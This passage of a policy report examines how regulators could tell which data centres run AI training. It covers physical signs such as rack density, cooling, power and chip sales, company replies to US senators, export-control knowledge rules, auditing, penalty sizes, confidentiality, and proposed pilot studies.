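The survey gives some idea of how quickly dense racks might become a less useful sign of AI computing. The share of sites with at least one rack of 20 kilowatts or more rose from 32 to 39 per cent in a year, and at that rate would reach 90 per cent in about seven more years. The share where the typical rack is that dense rose by only three percentage points, so a rule based on typical racks would probably stay useful longer than one that a single rack could trigger. Both figures include AI buildings, though, so they overstate how fast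 ordinary buildings are changing.

### Electricity meters, satellite images and chip sales

A utility could look at how a building's electricity demand changes from hour to hour as well as how large it is, but Ansari concludes that power use alone can't separate AI training from climate simulation, molecular modelling or financial modelling. Inference for the public tends to follow people's waking hours, while a long training run can keep demand high day and night. However, simulations and bitcoin mines can also run all night, and a provider can fill quiet hours with training. Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on power use would raise a false alarm.

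Small training runs can be hard to notice in a large building's total power use. Ansari cites BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, whose training used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts. That is about 0.2 per cent of the 66 megawatts that the invented building draws. The compute provider's 12 megawatts of training would be much easier to notice, especially if the demand of all its chips rose and fell together. But the engineering firm's 15 megawatts of simulations might follow the same pattern, and the building's main meter measures only the tenants' combined demand. Batteries that smoothed the site's demand to help the grid would also remove some of the evidence.

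Satellite photographs, which Epoch AI uses to track sites like Denton, can show a new hall, a substation, generators and cooling equipment. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat. This would help an inspector who lacked a list of sites or access to utility records. But a thermal image gives at best a rough estimate of the whole building's power use.

The cooling equipment outside a building may not show what runs inside either. Google told the senators that its data centres in Mesa, Arizona, Storey County, Nevada, and Dublin use air cooling, which removes the need for water. Google chooses such methods where water is scarce, regardless of what the computers are running. Outdoor fans can also remove heat from a closed loop of liquid that runs to the chips, so a row of fans on a roof is consistent with either air or liquid cooling inside.

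Chip sales records could distinguish accelerators from ordinary processors, which a photograph or a power meter can't do directly. They would reveal a tenant that had spread thousands of accelerators thinly through air-cooled halls. They would also show that the engineering firm owned 7,500 accelerators, but not that it used them for simulation.

Sales records may not show where a chip ends up. A chip maker may sell to a server manufacturer, which sells to a compute provider, which installs the machines in a building that belongs to someone else. The provider may later move or resell them. Ansari points out that US export controls provide no way to check who uses a chip after its sale or whether a buyer has diverted it through another country. Some researchers propose a register of chips, which would solve much of this problem if it recorded each move. It would still not include Anthropic's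 rented CPUs unless it covered ordinary processors, which are far more numerous and are in almost every office.

| Sign | What it can establish | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rack density | Whether the building can power dense machines | Thinly spread accelerators and ordinary processors |
| Liquid cooling | Whether the building can cool very dense machines | AI in air-cooled halls |
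| Electricity over time | The size and rhythm of the site's demand | Small training runs and which tenant is responsible |
| Satellite and thermal images | Where a site is, how big it is and whether it is running | The type of machines and their work |
| Chip purchases | Who first bought accelerators | Where the chips are now and what they run |

Combining the signs would help most when they fail for different reasons. A dense building whose tenant has bought 20,000 accelerators is a much stronger candidate than one about which nothing else is known. The inspector would learn very little by adding a thermal image to an electricity bill, because both measure the same power.

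### Using the signs to choose where to look

Defenders of physical proxies can accept all these errors and still argue that rack density and cooling could help a regulator choose which buildings to examine. A regulator with a few inspectors can't question every tenant in every large building, but it could ask the tenants in the chosen buildings what they run.

At the starting rates in the example, inspectors who visited the 73 buildings with the sign would find 57 of the 60 that ran AI, compared with about 44 if they chose 73 buildings at random. After ordinary buildings adopted the sign, inspectors would have to visit 93 buildings to find the same 57, and 93 random visits would find about 56.

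A mistaken inspection also does much less harm than a mistaken ban, so much weaker evidence can justify it. If a weather centre shows the sign, an inspector spends a day there and leaves. Under the moratorium bill, the same mistake would stop the centre from expanding until Congress ended the moratorium.

An authority could first check sites with racks above 50 kilowatts (13 per cent of those surveyed), then sites with racks above 20 kilowatts. It should also visit some randomly chosen buildings without either sign. Otherwise, it would never learn how much AI it was missing, and AI companies could gradually move to buildings that nobody checked.

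This reply works only if the authority has the legal power to question tenants. It also doesn't help if a moratorium requires classifying a building before any tenants have moved in.

A survey could settle how accurate the signs are. It would need a random sample of buildings above 20 megawatts, perhaps drawn from utilities' customer records. For each one, it would record

- the highest density the wiring and cooling allow,
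- the typical and highest densities in use,
- the share of racks with liquid cooling, and
- the share of power that goes to AI training, AI inference and other computing.

If 40 per cent of large buildings ran no AI, a sample of about 230 would include about 92 buildings without it. That would be enough to estimate the share of such buildings that show the sign to within about ten percentage points. Researchers would need to repeat the survey every year or two, because the share would change as owners refitted their halls. They would also have to decide in advance how much AI use makes a building count as an AI building, since many large colocation sites probably have at least one tenant that uses some.

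The Uptime Institute already asks about density, cooling and applications, but its published results include few figures that link a site's density to its workload. The subscriber edition of its latest cooling survey, Uptime Institute's *2026 Cooling Systems Survey [Results and Crosstab files]* (2026), is advertised as including breakdowns by organisation type, region and size. The Energy Information Administration could add the questions to the compulsory national survey it is planning. The building's operator could answer the first three, but a colocation operator would have to ask its tenants about the fourth. Donnellan and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of colocation companies collect even the simpler figure of how busy the servers are.

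## Whether operators and tenants would know and report the truth

Workload clauses and workload reports both depend on companies knowing what workloads are running and reporting them honestly. In January 2026, seven companies that build, run or fill data centres answered written questions from three US senators. Their letters give some idea of how such companies respond when they are not compelled to answer.

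### What seven companies told the Senate

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the companies on 15 December 2025 as part of an investigation into household electricity bills, and wanted replies by 12 January, according to *Senator Warren, Lawmakers Open Investigation into Big Tech Data Centers’ Role* (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). TechRepublic's *Elizabeth Warren, Other Senators Probe Whether AI Data Centers Are Driving Up* (2025) reported that they asked for projections of energy use up to 2030, details of tax breaks, and spending on lobbying. They probably also asked about the use of data centres for AI, since Google and Equinix both addressed it in their replies when they described their sites. None of the seven companies gave AI's share of the computing at any site.

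| Company | What it wrote about AI | What it left out, and any reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Equinix | AI is a fraction of customers' deployments, and no site in operation hosts only AI | Some details of customers and sites: contracts and commercial sensitivity |
| CoreWeave | It builds its infrastructure for AI | Terms of electricity contracts: commercial confidentiality |
| Digital Realty | Examples of AI that customers might run | Any figure for AI: no reason |
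| Google | The uses of a site change over time | Most terms of electricity contracts: competition, in the case of prices |
| Microsoft | AI has raised its data centres' energy needs | Energy use by site: contracts, customers' security and trade secrets |
| Amazon | One cluster has nearly 500,000 AI chips | Its electricity rates: no reason |
| Meta | Data centres are critical for AI | Its electricity rates: no reason |

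Equinix gave the most useful answer about AI, but a "fraction" of deployments could use almost any amount of power. If a site had 99 tenants using 50 kilowatts each and one AI tenant using 5 megawatts, AI would account for 1% of deployments but about half of the power.

Digital Realty, which has more than 5,000 customers, wrote in a letter that if firefighters use AI to predict where a forest fire may start, the work "could be happening inside a data center". An official who read the letter couldn't tell whether the company didn't know what its tenants run or was reluctant to say.

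A company can also give a wrong impression without lying. CoreWeave told the senators in a letter of 12 January that it had about 590 megawatts of active power in 41 data centres. Its annual report gives more than 850 megawatts in 43 data centres at the end of December. The figure in the letter probably dated from the previous autumn, but a reader who relied on it would have underestimated the company's power by about 30 per cent. A compulsory report with one fixed date for every figure would prevent this kind of error.

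Amazon volunteered the size of its Project Rainier cluster as evidence of American leadership in AI. Companies are therefore willing to publish some facts about accelerators when the publicity helps them, which weakens the argument that every such number is a trade secret.

In *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026), the senators complained that the companies hadn't answered questions about their contracts with utilities, including the rates they pay. In March, Warren and the Republican senator Josh Hawley asked the Energy Information Administration to make annual reports compulsory for data centres and other large users, according to *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2026).

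### What US export law expects a company to know

Export controls are a better test than a letter, because a company can face penalties for what it knew about its customers. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company can rent the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Indonesia. The Commerce Department hasn't generally treated renting a chip over a network as an export, so it relies on chip sellers and data-centre companies to notice who is training what.

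The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have set much more detailed controls on where the chips could go. The Commerce Department announced its withdrawal on 12 May 2025, three days before companies would have had to comply, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). The next day the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published two guidance documents and a policy statement on AI training.

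Under the policy statement, a company may need a licence if it knows that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, a summary by the law firm Crowell, lists three situations where this applies: a seller ships chips to a foreign compute provider that will train models for a company headquartered in China or another restricted country; a provider that already has the chips starts using them for such a customer; or an American supports the training in some other way.

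These duties depend on the meaning of "know", because if only actual knowledge counted, an operator could protect itself by never asking its tenants anything. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* explains that knowledge includes having reason to know, and Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* notes that the definition also covers awareness of a high probability. The Bureau of Industry and Security's policy statement adds that exporters may not "self-blind" to avoid needing a licence. A workload law could borrow this definition, so that an operator with obvious signs of undeclared AI couldn't plead ignorance.

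The bureau's long-standing advice on knowing your customer limits this definition, though, because exporters don't normally have to check what a customer has told them when there are no warning signs. A tenant's plausible lie can therefore protect both the tenant and the company that believes it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes warning signs, intended to make lying harder. Examples are a customer who avoids questions about who will use the chips and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run them. The guidance also recommends checks before a sale. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, these include getting the data centre to attest that the user may operate there and that the building can run the servers, and looking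 more closely at data centres with more than 10 megawatts of suitable infrastructure.

An operator can truthfully make that attestation because it knows its tenants' names and its own wiring, but the attestation doesn't cover what the tenants will compute. The bureau uses the 10-megawatt threshold as a physical proxy to choose where to look, not to decide who has broken the law. Like other thresholds in megawatts, it can miss a small site that trains a large model.

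Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) notes that a foreign company that supports such training may be put on the Entity List even if it has broken no rule. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to listed companies, so a foreign data centre could lose its source of chips.

US policymakers have since paid more attention to remote access. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the department control access to chips over a network much as it controls shipments. That month the department also made some chip sales to China possible, on conditions that include customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote use.

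### Three cases abroad

In June 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre, and the drives held data for training a model. The developer first signed the rental agreement through a subsidiary in Singapore. As Singapore tightened its scrutiny, the data-centre company asked the developer to sign through a Malaysian subsidiary instead. On this account, the data-centre company knew who its customer was and helped make the paperwork less informative.

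The newspaper reported a second case that November. Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecoms company, had spent around $100 million on about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta. The chips were for INF Tech, an AI start-up in Shanghai. Indosat knew this because it had found its customer before completing the purchase. Lawyers told the newspaper that the arrangement was legal as long as INF Tech's work didn't serve China's military or intelligence services. Indosat therefore had no violation to report, even though US law would have made it hard to ship the same chips to Shanghai.

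The third case is less clear. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with computers in data centres in Southeast Asia, had bought about $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that US officials were investigating whether it had helped Chinese companies get round the controls. Megaspeed said it complied with the law, and Nvidia said it had visited and found the chips where they should be. Those visits are good evidence that nobody had smuggled the chips into China, but can't show who was using them over a network.

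In the first two cases, the company that supplied the machines knew who the customer was, which suggests that providers could report customers' names. It is much less certain that the company knew what the customer's models were for. Journalists made all three cases public, and none of the accounts describes an operator that had reported its own customer to a government. Three cases can't show how common such arrangements are, since undiscovered ones may differ from these.

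The Malaysian case also shows why a form should include a customer's ultimate owner and headquarters. A form with only the name on the contract would have accurately recorded a Singapore company at first and a Malaysian one later.

### Work divided among providers

A developer can divide a large training run among several accounts or providers, so that no single provider sees enough computing to trigger a report. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that authorities could usually notice this if providers combined their records. Their scheme has four requirements:

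- Each provider records the machines a customer uses and for how long, the speed of the connections between them, and the amount of data going in and out. As Heim and colleagues found, providers already collect most of this without reading customers' code or data.
- Each provider verifies its customers' identities.
- Providers share records of large jobs with one another or with a central body, using codes in place of customers' names.
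- Somebody adds up jobs that belong to the same customer, including jobs that run one after another and jobs that exchange a lot of data.

The reporting threshold for a single job has to be much lower than the legal threshold for a model. Seferis and Fist suggest 10²⁴ operations where the law sets 10²⁶, so that the central body would hear about a run even if the developer split it into up to 100 equal parts.

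The proposal doesn't require providers to be certain that a job is training. A job that passes some but not all of the tests for size, speed and connections would count as "potentially training", and an inspector could look further. The proposal accepts the extra false alarms because fewer than ten providers are expected to be capable of training the most advanced models, and few companies are expected to be able to pay for it.

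That assumption suits a rule about the largest models better than one about ordinary leased buildings. A threshold of 10²³ operations would cover many more providers and customers, so inspectors would have much more work. The scheme also covers only companies that rent out computing. A tenant that owns its accelerators, like the engineering firm in the invented building, has no provider to record its jobs.

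All the providers would have to derive a customer's code from the same fact, such as the registration number of its ultimate parent company. If each provider invented its own code, the central body couldn't add the customer's jobs together. Using the parent company's number would also prevent a developer with five subsidiaries from looking like five small customers.

Seferis and Fist base their conclusion on reasoning about how training works, and report no trial with providers' real records. The method would fail in one case they identify, if the parts of a model could be trained with almost no communication between them, because nothing in the data traffic would then connect the jobs. They also expect the thresholds to need regular revision, because developers learn to train equally capable models with about a third as many operations each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations now might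 take about 10²⁵ in two years.

The scheme also depends on providers being able to recognise training. Rahman and Tajdari warn that it would fail if customers could disguise training from each provider separately. Their classifier was accurate on ordinary work but much weaker against the best new disguises.

### Records that can contradict a declaration

An official has more reason to trust a declaration when someone else holds a record that could contradict it. The compute provider in the invented building declares 30 megawatts, 20,000 accelerators and 12 megawatts of training. The table lists records that an official could compare with the provider's answers.

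| Answer | Record to compare | Who has it | What the comparison could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Readings from the tenant's meter | Operator | Very little |
| Number of accelerators | Invoices and lists of loan collateral | Chip sellers and lenders | Chips bought through another company |
| Customers' names | Bills and payments | Provider and its bank | A subsidiary with an unfamiliar name |
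| Share used for training | Telemetry and job schedules | Provider and its customers | Disguised training or forged readings |

An official can also compare the power each company reports with the number of accelerators it reports. The provider's figures imply 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, including its share of the server, compared with about 1.9 for the bank and 2 for the engineering firm. If the provider left out half of its accelerators, its power per accelerator would rise to 3 kilowatts and stand out. If it left out 4,000, the result would be about 1.9, the same as the bank's, and nobody would notice without checking the invoices.

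These comparisons work only if the records are independent. If an operator copies the tenant's figures into its report, it adds no new evidence, so it should send readings from its own meters instead.

### Who pays the auditor

An auditor can inspect the equipment lists and job schedules that a tenant would never give its landlord. But an auditor paid by the tenant has a reason to overlook problems.

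*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each plant chose and paid the auditor that measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true readings were above it. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

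Pollution is easier to check than a computing workload, because a second technician can test the same chimney, while a training job may have finished before the auditor arrives. The result still gives a workload authority good reason to choose the auditors itself, collect the fees from all tenants, and have a second auditor repeat some inspections. Tenants would also have to keep their job records long enough for the second auditor to check them.

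Employees may notice things that auditors miss. If a tenant sells computing power, the engineers who schedule its jobs would probably know if a customer that had declared inference was training a model, but the operator's technicians probably wouldn't. A law that protected only whistleblowers on the operator's staff would therefore leave out the most useful witnesses, who work for tenants and their customers. Legislators could also pay informants. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025, would give people who report chip-export violations a share of the resulting fines.

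### How large a penalty has to be

A company that cares only about money will lie if the gain is greater than the expected penalty. To deter it, an authority needs

chance of discovery × penalty > gain, or
penalty > gain ÷ chance of discovery.

Suppose a tenant would gain $6 million by declaring training as inference. The table shows how large the penalty would have to be with different checks. All the figures are invented, and the calculation assumes each check succeeds or fails independently of the others.

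| Checks | Chance of discovery | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|
| A form that nobody checks | 2% | $300 million |
| Audits of one tenant in five, which find half of the lies | 10% | $60 million |
| The same audits, and a 20% chance that an employee reports the lie | 28% | $21 million |
| Both of these, and a comparison of records that finds 40% of lies | 57% | $11 million |

If nobody checks the forms, the authority would need a penalty too large for most legislatures to approve or most courts to impose. With all three checks, the necessary penalty is less than twice the gain. Better checks are also fairer than enormous fines, because they spread the punishment over more of the companies that lied.

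Existing fines are often too small to deter violations. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation, which wouldn't outweigh a $6 million gain even if discovery were certain. Civil penalties under US export law, however, can reach twice the value of the transaction. A penalty of that size would deter a seller who makes a 20 per cent profit on a forbidden sale if the chance of discovery exceeds 10 per cent.

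The possibility of prison makes lying less attractive, because the manager who signs a false report would serve the whole sentence but receive little of the $6 million. A form that names a responsible person therefore deters lies better than one signed only in a company's name, provided that person has enough authority to find out the truth.

Leasing adds a difficulty because the formal tenant may be a subsidiary with few assets. Even with a 57 per cent chance of discovery, a subsidiary that could pay only $5 million would have an expected loss of $2.8 million, less than half of the gain. Applied Digital's lenders dealt with a similar risk by having CoreWeave guarantee its subsidiary's leases. A workload law could make the parent company liable in the same way.

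The same calculation shows why an authority shouldn't rely on landlords and operators to report their tenants. At the price per megawatt that Anthropic is due to pay in Hawesville, the compute provider's 30 megawatts would bring in about $71 million a year. If reporting the provider would cost the landlord a year's rent, and the landlord had a 10 per cent chance of being caught if it stayed silent, the penalty for silence would have to exceed $700 million. An operator risks much less by sending every tenant's meter readings automatically, because it doesn't have to accuse anyone.

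Large penalties can also frighten honest companies. Suppose 1,000 tenants file reports, 20 lie and 100 misunderstand the difference between training and inference. Five out of six wrong reports would be honest mistakes. The authority could let tenants correct mistakes within 30 days without penalty and reserve the heaviest penalties for those who knew their answers were false. It would also have to publish worked examples, such as how to classify a bank's fraud detection or a hospital's adjustments to a finished model.

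### Secrets worth keeping

Companies have good reasons for not publishing workloads. If a developer's training increased, competitors could work out when its next model might appear. Microsoft told the senators that details of individual sites could affect its obligations to federal agencies and national-security customers. Amazon's customers include the Central Intelligence Agency, and a public map of workloads like the agency's could help an attacker choose a target.

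These reasons justify limiting who reads a report, but not refusing to file one. Google wrote that the confidentiality terms in its electricity contracts allow disclosures that the law requires, although it may have to notify the other party. Equinix offered the senators combined, anonymous figures and confidential briefings. A law could require every company to provide much the same.

A *sealed report* goes only to named officials, who may use it only for purposes set out in the law. This keeps a developer's plans from its competitors, but a leak could expose every company at once. To reduce that risk, the authority could collect only totals and leave job schedules and telemetry with the tenant, who would have to keep them for an auditor. An inspector with a security clearance could review classified work, so that the public authority would receive only the site's total power.

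Publishing combined figures would inform the public without identifying anyone, as long as enough companies contribute to each total. If the invented building were the only data centre in its county, a county total of 12 megawatts of training would reveal the compute provider's exact figure. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when fewer than three companies contribute to it or when one company accounts for most of it. The authority could instead publish figures for a whole grid region, or wait two years, when a competitor would learn little from them.

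Regional totals would not satisfy residents who want to know what runs in the building next door. For them, the authority could publish each site's name, its total power, and whether an independent auditor had confirmed the tenants' reports. The industry is already familiar with auditors who see more than the public does. Meta, for example, has outsiders verify the energy and water figures in its annual sustainability report.

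Secrecy agreements between developers and local officials are harder to defend than a sealed reporting system, because the developer, rather than the legislature, largely decides what stays secret, and the public may not know that the agreement exists. The senators complained that companies ask officials to sign agreements that stop them from sharing information with their constituents, and that some companies hide a data centre's real owner behind a shell company.

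### A pilot that could settle the question

The disagreement about honesty is over whether operators know what their tenants run and whether tenants report it accurately. A pilot could measure each separately.

An authority could test operators' knowledge by asking each one to record its tenants' workload categories before the tenants file their own reports. Operators would give their sources, such as contracts, meters or conversations, and could answer "don't know". If they were right about nearly all their large tenants, that would justify a law relying on them much more than the current evidence does. If they mostly answered "don't know", the authority would have to go directly to tenants.

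To test how accurately tenants report, the authority could run a pilot with about 600 tenants, divided at random into three groups of about 200. The first group would only file reports. The second would also know that officials were going to compare their reports with meter readings and chip records. The third would know that an auditor chosen and paid by the authority might visit. At the end, auditors would inspect all the tenants in the same way, and nobody would face a penalty for what the auditors found. The pilot would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the share of inaccurate reports from 20 to 10 per cent.

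The sample would have to include retail colocation customers, tenants that lease whole halls, and compute providers with their own customers. Equinix alone has more than 10,000 customers, so finding 600 tenants should be possible, but volunteers may be more honest than other tenants. The Energy Information Administration could avoid this problem by choosing tenants at random for its planned compulsory survey, if it has the legal power to ask about workloads.

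Tenants in a pilot with no penalties would also have little reason to lie. To test whether auditors can catch deliberate deception, the organisers could secretly arrange for about 30 tenants to file false reports, some with help from engineers who know how to disguise training. The auditors would know that some reports had been planted, but not which ones. If they caught 24 of the 30, the authority could use a detection rate of 80 per cent in the deterrence formula instead of the invented figure, though the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent.
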